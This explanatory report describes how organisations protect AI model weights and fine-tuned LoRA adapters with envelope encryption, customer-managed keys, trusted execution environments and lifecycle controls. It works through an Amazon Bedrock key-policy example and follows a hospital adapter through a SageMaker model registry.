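# Protecting AI model weights and fine-tuned adapters with encryption, customer-managed keys and lifecycle controls

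## Background on weights, adapters and encryption keys

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs its task. A mid-sized language model has billions of them, stored in ordinary files that anyone with access can copy. The software that runs a model is mostly generic and often free, so a copy of the weights is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model. Companies protect weights much as they protect other valuable data, by encrypting the files, restricting the use of the decryption keys and tracking copies until deletion. Unlike an archive of contracts, however, a model in service cannot stay encrypted most of the time, because a computer has to do arithmetic on the weights to produce an answer, and conventionally encrypted weights must be decrypted first.

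A deployed model often involves several companies. The vendor owns the base model, a general model that can be trained further. The host runs the machines and the service. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank, uses the model and may have trained it further on its own records. The vendor and host are sometimes the same company. Splitting these roles complicates protection because the company that controls a decryption key often doesn't run the machines that hold the decrypted weights.

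Stolen weights are also a lasting loss, because their owner can't invalidate them the way one can change a leaked password. A decrypted weight file runs on any suitable machine, without any contact with its owner, for as long as someone keeps a copy. Deleting the original or cancelling its encryption key doesn't affect the copy. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week strangers were sharing them on file-sharing networks. The commercial damage from such a leak shrinks as better models appear, though it may not if the weights carry traces of confidential training data.

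Most security guidance therefore focuses on prevention. RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes weights as an AI system's core intellectual property and warns that theft or tampering can lead to replicas, degraded performance or targeted attacks. It recommends encrypting weights in storage and on the network, limiting access by role, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices.

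### Low-rank adapters

Few institutions train a language model from nothing. Most take a base model and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a second file as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now the common way to make an adapter: a small set of extra weights for one task or institution. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product corrects it:

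W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. The constant α scales the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect when training begins.

The saving comes from the shapes of B and A. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the number in the matrix they correct. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a matrix of this size in each of its 36 layers, along with six others of various shapes, according to its published configuration file. A rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices in every layer has about 43.6 million weights. Its file takes up 87 MB at two bytes per weight, or 175 MB at four. The full model's weights, as Qwen distributes them, take up 16.4 GB.

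These figures match practice. The developer gscfwid offers a 175 MB adapter for Qwen3-8B, *Qwen3-8B-PeriComp*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It belongs to a family of adapters that detect complications around surgery, according to gscfwid's documentation in *PeriComp*. The adapter's size is consistent with either rank 16 at four bytes per weight or rank 32 at two bytes. On a 100-megabit connection, the adapter takes about 14 seconds to copy and the full model about 22 minutes. An alarm triggered by very large outgoing transfers may therefore catch the theft of a base model but miss the theft of an adapter.

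Some adapters are far smaller. Hu and colleagues specialised GPT-3, whose weights fill 350 GB, with an adapter of only 35 MB by using rank 4 on just two kinds of matrix. They calculated that the base model and a hundred such adapters would take about 354 GB to store, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

An adapter file is small but can contain everything an institution's training achieved. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapter covers all of the model's layers. It falls behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. The same article points out that one server can keep many adapters in memory and apply them to different requests at once. A host that works this way may keep several customers' adapters on the same machine,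 all using one base model.

A deployer can also merge the adapter into the base model by computing W′ once and saving the result. The merged model is as large as the base model and runs with no extra delay. Anyone who has both models can still recover the correction, up to rounding, by subtracting the base weights from the merged weights.

### What a stolen adapter gives away

An adapter works only with its base model. A thief who has both can run the deployer's full specialised model. If the base model is open, the thief can download it, and the adapter's metadata usually includes its name. An adapter for a closed model is unusable unless the thief also obtains the base model's weights.

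The correction is still informative on its own. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can tell what an adapter does from its weights alone, without the base model or any training data. This is difficult because infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. Multiplying B by any invertible r by r matrix M, and A by the inverse of M, leaves BA unchanged. Han and colleagues therefore convert every adapter to a standard form, using two routine matrix decompositions, before giving the result to a small neural network. Across collections of language and image adapters, the network classified adapters by their attributes, predicted their performance and retrieved similar ones. A thief would need a comparable collection of adapters to train such a network, but a deployer still should not assume that an adapter for a closed model is meaningless to outsiders.

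A thief who has the base model can learn more. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes how to train an additional adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how fine-tuning changed it, such as what topic the training covered. The training examples are fine-tuned variants of one base model, each paired with a question and the correct answer.

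The more serious concern for a hospital or a bank is the exposure of individual records. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He et al., 2025) tested fifteen such attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA. The basic signal is the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text and tends to be lower for texts it has trained on. Some texts are easy to predict even without training on them, so the stronger attacks compare the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's. If the fine-tuned model's loss is much lower, this suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning set. The attacker in these tests had the adapter and the public base model, as would anyone who stole an adapter for an open model.

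Against versions of Llama-2, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.775 on medical exam questions, 0.765 on news articles and 0.721 on assistant conversations. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen outside one; guessing gives 0.5. Ran and colleagues had kept the training short to avoid overfitting, which would have made the attacks easier. An AUC of 0.775 falls well short of proof about any one person, and the attack only tests text the thief already has. But if a model was trained on one clinic's files, knowing that a person's record was among them is itself medical information. Ran and colleagues tried four defences. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning each lowered the risk while keeping the model useful. Weight decay and differential privacy, which adds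 calibrated noise during training, did not achieve both results.

### Envelope encryption

Encrypting a weight file means guarding a short key instead of a large file. Cloud providers offer a key management service (KMS) to protect such keys. A KMS stores master keys and uses them on request without releasing them, typically inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices built to keep keys from leaving in readable form.

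A KMS does not encrypt the weights directly. Google's service accepts at most 64 KiB in one request, and that of Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes less than 4 KB, according to AWS's *Basic concepts*. A 16.4 GB model is about 250,000 times too large for Google's limit and about four million times too large for that of AWS. The usual solution is to encrypt the file with one key and then encrypt that key with another. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives the procedure, which for a weight file runs as follows:

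1. The machine that has the weights generates a random data key.
2. It encrypts the weights with the data key, preferably using 256-bit AES in a mode called GCM, which also reveals any later alteration of the file.
3. It has the KMS encrypt, or "wrap", the data key under a master key.
4. It stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights and discards the readable data key.

To use the weights again, a machine fetches the encrypted file and sends the wrapped data key to the KMS. The KMS checks that the caller has permission, unwraps the data key and returns it, and the machine uses it to decrypt the file. The master key never leaves the KMS, but the machine that receives the data key can read everything encrypted with it.

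This layering makes keys easy to change because, as AWS's *About data encryption* notes, an owner can re-encrypt the data keys alone and leave the bulk data as it is. Deleting the master key also makes every encrypted copy that depends on it unreadable, including forgotten backups. It does not affect copies that somebody has already decrypted.

An owner can wrap one data key for a whole file or separate keys for smaller parts of it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a weight-file format with a separate data key for each tensor, a block of weights such as a single matrix. Qwen3-8B has 399 tensors, and encrypting all of them adds less than 100 KB to the file. With this format, an owner can encrypt only the fine-tuned tensors, and a program can decrypt only the tensors it needs. A digital signature reveals tampering, and the header stays readable so that existing software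 can locate data in the file. Tensor names and shapes therefore remain visible, which for an adapter would include its rank.

### Who holds the master key

Whoever controls the master key decides which machines can decrypt the weights. Cloud customers can leave that control with the provider, control the key themselves while it stays on the provider's hardware, or keep the key outside the provider's systems. AWS documents these options in more detail than most providers, and its categories are a guide to the rest of the market.

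| Kind of key | Location of the master key | Who sets the access policy | Can the customer see a usage log? | Who controls deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-owned | Provider's KMS | Provider | No | Provider |
| Customer-managed | Provider's KMS | Customer | Yes | Customer |
| Externally held | Customer's own key manager, plus a second key in the provider's KMS | Customer | Yes, on both sides | Customer |

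AWS also has an older, intermediate type, the AWS managed key, whose policy and usage the customer can view but not change. AWS services launched since 2021 do not use it. By default, they encrypt customer data with provider-owned keys at no charge.

With a customer-managed key, the customer sets the policy, reads the log and can schedule the key for deletion, but the provider stores the key in its own hardware and its services use the key on the customer's behalf. For example, a customer can issue a grant that lets an AWS service use the key for background work when nobody at the customer is making a request. The customer can block or review use of the key, but the service that runs the weights still has access to them in readable form.

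A customer can go further by holding the key outside the cloud provider. AWS's *External key stores* describes a system in which the customer runs a key manager outside AWS, along with proxy software that passes requests to it. AWS encrypts each item with its own key before the external manager encrypts it again, so neither side can decrypt it alone. When the customer turns off the proxy, which AWS's launch announcement called "a kill switch you control," all new encryption and decryption under those keys stops. Services that already have a data key in memory keep working until the key expires from their cache or the customer deactivates the resource. Amazon's storage service, for instance, can keep data keys for a few minutes.

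That control reduces reliability. If the proxy fails or takes too long to respond, typically more than 250 milliseconds, the customer may be unable to start virtual machines or read stored files. A customer who loses the external key also loses everything encrypted under it. AWS expects only a small percentage of customers to use the feature and recommends it only where a regulation requires it. AWS is not a neutral adviser on whether customers should keep their keys elsewhere, but the risk of outages is real and customers bear it.

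### One request, from disk to memory

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (stored on disk), data in transit (moving over a network) and data in use (loaded in memory for computation). If a cloud host runs a hospital's fine-tuned model and the hospital has encrypted its adapter under a customer-managed key, answering a single question involves data in all three states.

Before the question arrives, the adapter is at rest. The disk contains ciphertext and a wrapped data key, so someone who steals it gets nothing usable. When the host's server needs the adapter, the file travels across the network inside an encrypted connection. In some designs the file is still ciphertext when it arrives, and in others the storage service has already decrypted it, so only the connection protects it. In both cases, a machine at the host sends the KMS a request to unwrap the data key, and the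 KMS checks the hospital's policy, logs the call and returns the readable key to the host.

The server now decrypts the adapter into its main memory and copies the plaintext weights to the graphics processor (GPU) that will do the computation. The question arrives over its own encrypted connection. The server decrypts it and converts it to numbers, which the GPU multiplies by W and by BA. The server then encrypts the answer and sends it back to the hospital. The weights stay in memory as plaintext for the next question.

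Zhu and colleagues also found that encryption slowed loading but not use. Loading an encrypted Qwen3-8B took 25.6 seconds, against 4.6 for the unencrypted file. Most of the extra time went into copying data between buffers; for one tensor of about 300 MiB, decryption itself made up 14% of the loading time. Once loaded, the model produced about 22 tokens (word fragments) per second in both cases, because the software decrypts each tensor once, during loading, and keeps the plaintext in memory.

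The hospital's key log records when the host unwrapped a data key, which may happen once a day or once a week, but not how many questions the model answered in between or who looked at the memory. If the hospital revokes the key, the host cannot load the adapter again, but a copy that is already running keeps running until somebody shuts it down.

Homomorphic encryption, the best-known method for computing on data that stay encrypted throughout, is still far too slow for this purpose. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a model with about 100 million weights, roughly an eightieth of the number in Qwen3-8B, took several minutes for one pass through the network. A language model needs one such pass for every token it generates.

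### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The practical alternative is to decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a machine that the processor isolates from the rest, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that it generates and does not expose to software. A program inside the TEE works with plaintext, while an administrator who copies the machine's memory from outside gets ciphertext. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, and Nvidia offers a corresponding mode on its recent data centre GPUs, where most model computation takes place. With a TEE, the owner of the weights no longer has to trust the host's staff, but does have to trust the chip maker's design and the program inside the TEE. A flaw in that program can still leak the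 weights.

A dishonest host could falsely claim to have a TEE, and attestation lets a remote party check the claim. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software the TEE has loaded and signs a report containing that fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the chip maker. The remote party checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects, and can refuse to release a decryption key unless both checks pass. The format by Zhu and colleagues allows for such a condition, though they assume that the service releasing the keys is trustworthy and do not examine it. Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the program's code to determine whether it is safe.

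### Three arrangements

How much these tools can help a deployer depends on who owns the base model and whose machines it runs on. Three arrangements cover most cases.

When a vendor's closed model runs on a host's machines, the deployer sends its questions to a cloud service and never receives the base weights. If the deployer fine-tunes the model through the service, the host also stores the resulting adapter, and the deployer may never receive the file. The deployer can often encrypt the adapter with its own key, but the base model is encrypted with keys held by the vendor or the host. The host's machines process both in plaintext.

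When a deployer runs an open model itself, the base weights are public and need no secrecy, but the deployer still has to make sure that nobody has altered its copy. The adapter does have to be kept secret. The deployer holds the keys, runs the software, sees the plaintext and can delete the adapter without asking anyone. If it rents its machines, a cloud provider still has physical control of the hardware, so some of the concerns about a host still apply.

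**A vendor's closed model on the deployer's machines.** A government agency or a bank may want to use a closed model but refuse to let its data leave its premises, so the vendor has to install the weights there. Here it is the vendor that worries about the machine's operator. The deployer also has secrets in its prompts and in any adapter it has trained, and it has reason to be wary of vendor software it cannot inspect.

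### Who might take the weights

A protection that stops one kind of thief may do nothing against another. Four kinds of thief matter here, and they differ mainly in how close they already are to accessing the plaintext.

**An outsider** breaks in over the network or buys stolen login details. Encryption at rest works well if the outsider reaches only a disk, a backup or a misconfigured storage folder, but badly if they take over an account with permission to decrypt, because the KMS will still unwrap data keys for that account. The remaining defences are narrow permissions and logs that someone reviews.

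**An insider at the deployer** has legitimate access, perhaps as the engineer who loads the adapter every week. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to an employee of an early-access customer. A vendor that ships weights to a deployer's machines takes on this risk with every customer.

**An insider at the host or the vendor** can access the machines where the weights are in use. Someone with administrator rights may be able to copy a server's memory, and no choice of master key prevents that. Of the measures described here, only a TEE directly addresses this threat, and only if the insider cannot also change the program running inside it.

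**A state** can do everything the others can, with more money and patience. It can recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or keep captured ciphertext for years. It can also legally order a company within its reach to hand over data. An externally held key is most clearly useful against such an order, because the provider cannot decrypt the stored files without the customer's key manager. The key does not protect a model that the provider is already running. RAND's security levels for AI companies rank defences by the strongest attacker they can withstand, with the most capable states at the top.

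## Encrypting a fine-tuned model on Amazon Bedrock with a customer's key

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that runs models from Amazon and other companies and lets customers fine-tune some of them. Suppose a bank fine-tunes Amazon Nova Pro, one of Amazon's own closed models, to help its loan officers. Amazon is the vendor and the host, and the bank is the deployer. The bank wants to encrypt the fine-tuned model with a customer-managed key so that it can cut off access if something goes wrong.

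### From training files to a running model

The bank uploads its training examples to a bucket, a storage container in its own AWS account. An engineer then starts a fine-tuning job, choosing the base model, the examples and, optionally, an encryption key. When training ends, Bedrock writes the performance metrics to a bucket the bank chooses and the model files to a bucket AWS controls, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. Bedrock does not keep the training examples after the job.

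The bank never handles the weights. To use the model, it creates a deployment and receives an identifier, which its software uses to send prompts. AWS's *Deploy a custom model for on-demand inference* describes this pay-per-use option. It is available for models that customers have fine-tuned since 16 July 2025 from one of four Nova models or from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The bank can instead reserve computing capacity, which AWS calls Provisioned Throughput. Some older guidance, such as AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, still describes reserved capacity as compulsory.

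If the bank does not choose a key, Bedrock encrypts the model files with AWS-owned keys, which the bank can neither see nor audit.

The bank has to consider its own buckets separately, because their encryption depends on how it has set them up. They hold training examples as readable text, which a thief may find more useful than the weights. AWS recommends a customer-managed key for those buckets as well as for the model. Whichever key the customer chooses, a fine-tuned model can still repeat some of its training data in its answers. AWS advises customers to filter out confidential data before training if the model must not expose it. A customer who forgets to do so has to delete the model, clean the data and train again.

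### What the bank permits Bedrock to do

If the bank does choose its own key, Bedrock gets permission to use it through a grant, a KMS record that lets a named party perform certain operations with a key. When the job starts, Bedrock asks KMS for what AWS calls a primary grant, which covers four operations:

- **DescribeKey** lets Bedrock check that the engineer has entered a valid key.
- **GenerateDataKey** gives Bedrock a new data key, along with a copy wrapped under the bank's master key.
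- **Decrypt** lets Bedrock unwrap a data key later.
- **CreateGrant** lets Bedrock issue narrower grants for particular tasks.

The narrower grants, which AWS calls secondary grants, can include any of these operations except CreateGrant, so a task running under one cannot pass the permission on. Bedrock creates them for background tasks such as fine-tuning, copying a model or setting up Provisioned Throughput, and retires each one as soon as its task finishes. The primary grant lasts until the bank deletes the model.

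Bedrock can therefore unwrap the model's data key for as long as the model exists, without the bank approving each use. The bank can withdraw this permission.

### A key policy for the bank

Every customer-managed key has exactly one key policy, a list of statements about who may do what with the key. The policy usually refers to roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. AWS provides a template for customers who want to separate the role that trains a model from the role that invokes it, meaning the role that sends it prompts. The bank's version might look like this:

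| Role | User | Permitted operations on the key | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training role | Machine learning engineers | DescribeKey, GenerateDataKey, Decrypt, CreateGrant | Only through Bedrock in Northern Virginia |
| Invoking role | The loan officers' application | Decrypt | Only through Bedrock in Northern Virginia |
| Key administrator | Security team | Edit the policy, revoke grants, disable the key | None |

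The key administrator is an addition to AWS's template, which covers only training and invoking. Without one, nobody at the bank might have permission to revoke Bedrock's grant.

The training role can create a model under the bank's key. Because it has Decrypt permission, it can also invoke the model unless the bank blocks that elsewhere. The invoking role can use a finished model but cannot encrypt a new one or issue a grant. Both roles also need permission to use Bedrock itself, which the bank sets in AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM). Neither role can download the weights from AWS's bucket.

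The condition in the last column, kms:ViaService, stops people from using these permissions outside Bedrock. An engineer with the training role can start a fine-tuning job but cannot ask KMS directly to decrypt a wrapped data key. AWS explains that the condition applies only when a service makes a request on behalf of a customer's user or role. It therefore restricts the bank's staff and software, but not what Bedrock does on its own behalf under the grant.

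Bedrock's grant alone would let Bedrock load the model for anyone with permission to call it. To prevent this, Bedrock uses the training role's GenerateDataKey permission to produce a small ciphertext, which it stores next to the model. When another role tries to use the model, Bedrock tests whether that role can decrypt the ciphertext. A caller without Decrypt permission on the bank's key fails the test, however broad its Bedrock permissions are.

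A caller therefore needs permission under both IAM and the key policy, and the bank can put a different team in charge of each. This split is not possible for a model encrypted with an AWS-owned key, because the customer cannot write a policy for that key. AWS does not say whether Bedrock repeats the permission check for every prompt or caches the result.

### What the audit log records

CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records activity involving both the key and the model. When Bedrock obtains a primary grant, the log entry shows which of the bank's roles started the job, the time, the key, the grant's identifier and the four operations it allows. It also lists Bedrock as the party that receives the grant and may retire it. A new grant when nobody had planned to train or copy a model would be worth investigating.

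CloudTrail records most calls to the model by default, including who made the call, when, from which network address and to which model, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. These records can be used to count prompts, which the key's own usage log does not do. If the model streams its answer word by word, CloudTrail adds a second entry with the number of tokens, which in AWS's example is 18,694 for the prompt and 356 for the answer. Counting both entries as calls will overestimate usage.

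AWS's sample CloudTrail entry for a model call contains neither the prompt nor the answer. Customers have to turn on recording for some activity, such as calls to agents built on Bedrock, and pay extra for it. By default they can view only recent events, so they also have to set up a "trail" to keep a continuing record. The most important limit for a customer worried about its host is that CloudTrail records requests to AWS's services, so it would not show somebody at AWS reading the memory of a server that runs the model.

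### Copies and imported models

By default, a custom model is available only in the account and region where the customer created it. The bank can copy it to another region. AWS's *Share a model for another account to use* explains that the bank can also share it with another account in the same AWS organisation, which is a group of accounts under common management. The receiving account must copy the model before using it.

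According to AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models* (2026), the role that makes the copy needs permission to run Bedrock copy jobs and, if the original is encrypted with a customer-managed key, permission to decrypt with that key. If the copy will also be encrypted with a customer-managed key, the role needs permission to encrypt with the copy's key. AWS's *CreateModelCopyJob* reference page shows that choosing a key for the copy is optional. If the customer doesn't choose one, Bedrock uses an AWS-owned key.

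This leaves a gap in the bank's policy. To copy the model, a role needs Decrypt permission on the original's key, which the invoking role already has. If the bank also gives that role permission to run copy jobs, perhaps by attaching a policy that allows everything in Bedrock, anyone using the role can create a second copy under an AWS-owned key. Revoking the grant on the bank's key would not affect that copy. AWS's key policy template does not distinguish between invoking and copying, so the bank has to restrict copying through IAM. It can also use IAM to limit which regions copies may exist in.

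The bank could also fine-tune an open model, such as Llama or Mistral, outside Bedrock and then import it. For imported models, the customer's key adds a second layer of encryption on top of the AWS-owned encryption, according to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*. The grants are similar, but Bedrock also creates secondary grants for on-demand inference, a purpose that AWS does not list for models fine-tuned within Bedrock.

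When the bank imports a model, it has the weights and can move them to another host if it is unhappy with AWS. But it also has to protect the copy in its own bucket, which Bedrock's grants do not cover. AWS strongly recommends uploading the model as Safetensors, a format that stores only numbers. Files in the older Pickle format can contain code that runs when a program opens them.

### How much control revocation gives

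The main reason to pay for a customer-managed key is that the customer can revoke access to it. AWS says that if customers revoke the grant or remove Bedrock's access in the key policy, Bedrock "won't be able to access the custom model". This is true of the stored files, since Bedrock needs KMS to decrypt their data key.

A change to a grant, including revocation, usually takes effect throughout KMS within a few seconds but can take several minutes, according to AWS's *Retiring and revoking grants*. Each secondary grant has its own identifier, so the administrator should list all the key's grants and revoke any that a running job still holds.

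Changing the key policy is more error-prone. Deleting the statement about the training role does not cancel the grant that Bedrock obtained when that role started the job, because a grant is a separate permission. The administrator would have to add a statement that explicitly denies Bedrock access. Disabling the key is simpler and reversible, but it affects everything encrypted under that key, which is a good reason to use a separate key for each important model.

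What happens to a model that is already running is less clear. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* says that, in AWS services generally, when a master key becomes unusable, data keys already in use keep working until the service needs KMS again. Its example is an encrypted disk attached to a virtual server. The server's hardware keeps an unencrypted data key while the disk is attached, so disabling the master key has no immediate effect. But if someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again, the attempt fails.

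A loaded model may depend on the key even less than that disk does, because its weights are normally already in plaintext, while the hardware still uses the disk's data key for every read and write. AWS warns that services handle data keys differently and refers customers to each service's documentation. The Bedrock guide, however, does not specify how soon a running model must stop after revocation or whether Bedrock removes it from memory, for either on-demand deployments or Provisioned Throughput.

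If Bedrock uses the stored ciphertext to test each caller's permission on every request, disabling the key would block new prompts even while the weights remain in memory. Revoking only Bedrock's grant might not block them, because the test depends on the caller's own permission. Disabling the key would then be the safer choice in an emergency, but AWS has not published whether Bedrock tests callers on every request.

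In *Caching for deleted keys*, a thread on AWS's community forum, re:Post, a customer asks about a statement that services cache keys for between five minutes and 24 hours. The reply repeats the range and adds that exact times for the services in question are not public. The range does not settle the matter, because the customer gives no source for it and it concerns keys held outside AWS.

A bank that needs a dependable cut-off should therefore not rely on the key alone. It can also delete the deployment, which ends on-demand use but leaves the stored model in place, and remove the invoking role's permission to call Bedrock. To measure the delay, it can fine-tune a model on harmless data, send it a steady stream of prompts and revoke the grant. The result would apply only to Bedrock as it worked on the day of the test.

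### Four attackers

**Someone steals the stored files.** An attacker who copies the model files from AWS's bucket or takes a disk from a data centre gets only ciphertext. The bank's key provides this protection, but so would the AWS-owned key that Bedrock uses by default. *Use Customer-Managed Keys to Encrypt Custom Models*, by the security company Trend Micro, rates the lack of a customer-managed key as a high risk, but theft from storage alone does not justify that rating.

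The bank's policy does help if the thief later obtains one of the bank's roles. The role can use the key only through Bedrock, so the thief cannot send the stolen data key directly to KMS and decrypt the files.

**An employee has more access than they need.** An analyst in another department might have permission to invoke every model in the bank's account. That analyst can use the fine-tuned model if it is encrypted with an AWS-owned key. If it is encrypted with the bank's key and the key policy does not include the analyst's role, the ciphertext test fails and the analyst cannot use the model. A customer-managed key adds more protection against this attacker than against the other three.

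The protection depends on how carefully the bank writes the key policy. If a customer creates a key without specifying a policy, AWS attaches a default that lets IAM policies in the account grant access to the key, as the blog post *AWS KMS Key Policies* explains. An employee whose IAM policy allows every KMS operation would then have access to the key. A key administrator can also edit the key policy to include their own role. The bank can reduce this risk by having different people administer keys and manage Bedrock, and by setting an alert for changes to the key policy.

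**Someone steals the invoking role.** The key does not stop an attacker who obtains the temporary credentials of the loan officers' application. KMS allows the attacker's requests because the role has Decrypt permission and the requests come through Bedrock. The attacker can't download the weights, but can query the model, try to make it repeat training data and run up the bank's bill. If the role has permission to copy models, the attacker can also make a copy that the bank's key does not control.

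The audit log is the main way to notice such an attack, for example by showing calls from an unfamiliar network address. The security company Sysdig reports in *Bedrock Slip*, its study of how attackers abuse unauthorised access to Bedrock, that AWS changed how CloudTrail recorded some failed calls in July 2024. AWS told Sysdig that the change was intentional but not yet documented. A bank that relies on automatic alerts should therefore test them regularly.

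Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from deleting a model. Bedrock offers login tokens called API keys, which are unrelated to encryption keys. According to Detection.FYI's detection rule *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action*, a stolen token can let an attacker delete custom models or turn off logging, because the standard permissions that come with it include such actions. An encryption key policy that excludes the token's user would keep the attacker from reading the model but not from deleting it.

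**The attacker works for the host.** An AWS engineer wants to copy the model from the memory of the server that runs it. The bank's key does not stop this attack, and it would not at another host either. The bank could revoke the grant if it learned of the attack, but the attack would not appear in its log.

AWS tries to prevent this by other means. *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that all Bedrock models now run on Mantle, an inference engine with "zero operator access". According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS staff cannot sign in to the machines, which have no remote login tools or serial consoles. Mantle accepts only signed software updates, and the parts that handle weights produce signed attestation measurements. If the bank had chosen Llama instead of Nova, Meta's staff would have no access either. The Bedrock team runs the accounts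 in which other companies' models operate, and AWS's *Data protection* states that the model providers cannot enter them.

These measures matter much more against an insider at the host than the choice of master key does. They make casual snooping harder and would force a dishonest engineer to get altered software through AWS's signing process. However, the description of them is AWS's own, and it covers the engine that answers prompts, not the machines that fine-tune models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that zero operator access has exceptions for particular models, and that AWS may store or review prompts and answers in limited circumstances.

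The bank also has no documented way to make attestation a condition of using its key. The grant in AWS's sample log entry names Bedrock and lists the four operations, but does not require the machine that receives the data key to run any particular software. AWS chooses that software, and the bank has to trust its choice.

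## Following one adapter through a model registry, from training to deletion

Unlike a customer who fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, an institution that fine-tunes an open model handles the weights itself, and it soon has many copies to manage. Suppose a hospital trains an adapter for Qwen3-8B to flag likely complications in surgical notes. It rents machines through SageMaker, AWS's service for training and running models, and keeps its files in its own buckets in S3, AWS's storage service. It uses a model registry to catalogue the versions it has trained and record which one is in use.

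*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 controls for protecting model weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* is part of the same guide. The table below matches the most relevant controls to the stages of the adapter's life.

| Stage | Copies that exist | Key that covers them | Control in RAND's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Patient notes, checkpoints, disks of the training machines | Hospital's key on buckets and attached disks; host's key on system disks | Encrypt weights during generation and storage (MW.CPMW-2); keep them off local devices (MW.SSI-1) |
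| Registration | Finished adapter, registry entry | Hospital's key, set separately for each | Keep a central inventory (MW.ISM-2) |
| Signing | Adapter plus a signature file | No change; the signing key encrypts nothing | Verify hashes and signatures (MW.DIDV-2) |
| Approval | No new copies | No change | Restrict access by role (MW.ACA-2) |
| Promotion | Production copy, server's disk and memory, perhaps a merged model | Hospital's production key; none for memory | Encrypt in transit (MW.CPMW-1); segment systems (MW.NSC-2) |
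| Key rotation | Old versions and replicas | Old and new master keys | None |
| Replacement | Earlier adapters, backups | The key in force when each was made | Back up weights securely (MW.BR-1) |
| Deletion | Any copy the hospital has missed | Possibly none | None |

The two gaps are in the list of weight controls. RAND's wider guidance does include decommissioning, but under system design and operation, while most of its advice on weights appears under deployment. A hospital that followed only the 19 controls would have no plan for destroying an adapter.

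### Copies made during training

The training machine reads the patient notes from one of the hospital's buckets. During training, the software saves intermediate versions of the adapter, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not waste the whole run. The hospital then picks the checkpoint that performs best in tests. The rejected ones often stay in the bucket, although each is a working adapter. Some may reveal more about their training records than the chosen version does, because checkpoints are often rejected for overfitting, which makes membership inference attacks easier.

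According to AWS's *Key Management*, the hospital can use its own key for the buckets and for the disks that SageMaker attaches to notebooks, training machines and model servers. It cannot use its key for the disks that hold the machines' operating systems, which AWS encrypts with an AWS key. It also cannot choose the key on machines with built-in drives, including many GPU machines, because a hardware module does the encryption.

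Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's equivalent service, has similar limits. Customers can use their own key to encrypt the storage account that holds job outputs and logs, but not the system and temporary disks of the training machines. Microsoft encrypts the temporary disk only if the customer has turned on a "high business impact" setting, which must be done when creating the workspace. That setting also wipes the temporary disk between jobs and reduces the diagnostic data that Microsoft collects.

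The hospital's key does not cover these disks, so revoking it would not make them unreadable, and the hospital depends on the host to delete them. Azure deletes a training machine's system disk when the cluster scales down, so a team that always keeps one machine ready to avoid startup delays also keeps that machine's disk.

Job names can also leak information. Microsoft may collect job names and environment variables as diagnostic data, and warns against putting sensitive information in job names because its support engineers may see them.

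### What a registry records and what its key covers

AWS's *Register and Deploy Models with Model Registry* describes SageMaker's catalogue, which groups a model's versions and stores metadata, such as training metrics, and each version's approval status. MLflow, a widely used open-source alternative, records versions, tags, descriptions and stages such as "Staging" and "Production". In both, the entry describes the adapter and gives its location, but the weights are in a storage bucket, so the registry and the adapter have to be encrypted separately.

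| Registry | What the registry's customer-managed key covers | Where the customer sets the adapter's key |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Model Registry | "Model package information" | S3 bucket |
| MLflow App on SageMaker | Data that SageMaker manages for the app | S3 bucket |
| Azure Machine Learning | Job history, model descriptions and tags, search indexes | Storage account |

AWS's *ModelPackageSecurityConfig* documents the optional key for SageMaker's registry. SageMaker can also run MLflow for a customer as an "MLflow App", which has supported customer-managed keys only since August 2026, according to AWS's *SageMaker MLflow now supports customer managed keys* (2026). Even with that option on, S3 encrypts a hospital's adapter with a key that Amazon manages unless the hospital has also changed the bucket's settings, so the hospital could easily turn on the option and mistakenly assume that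 its adapter is under its own key.

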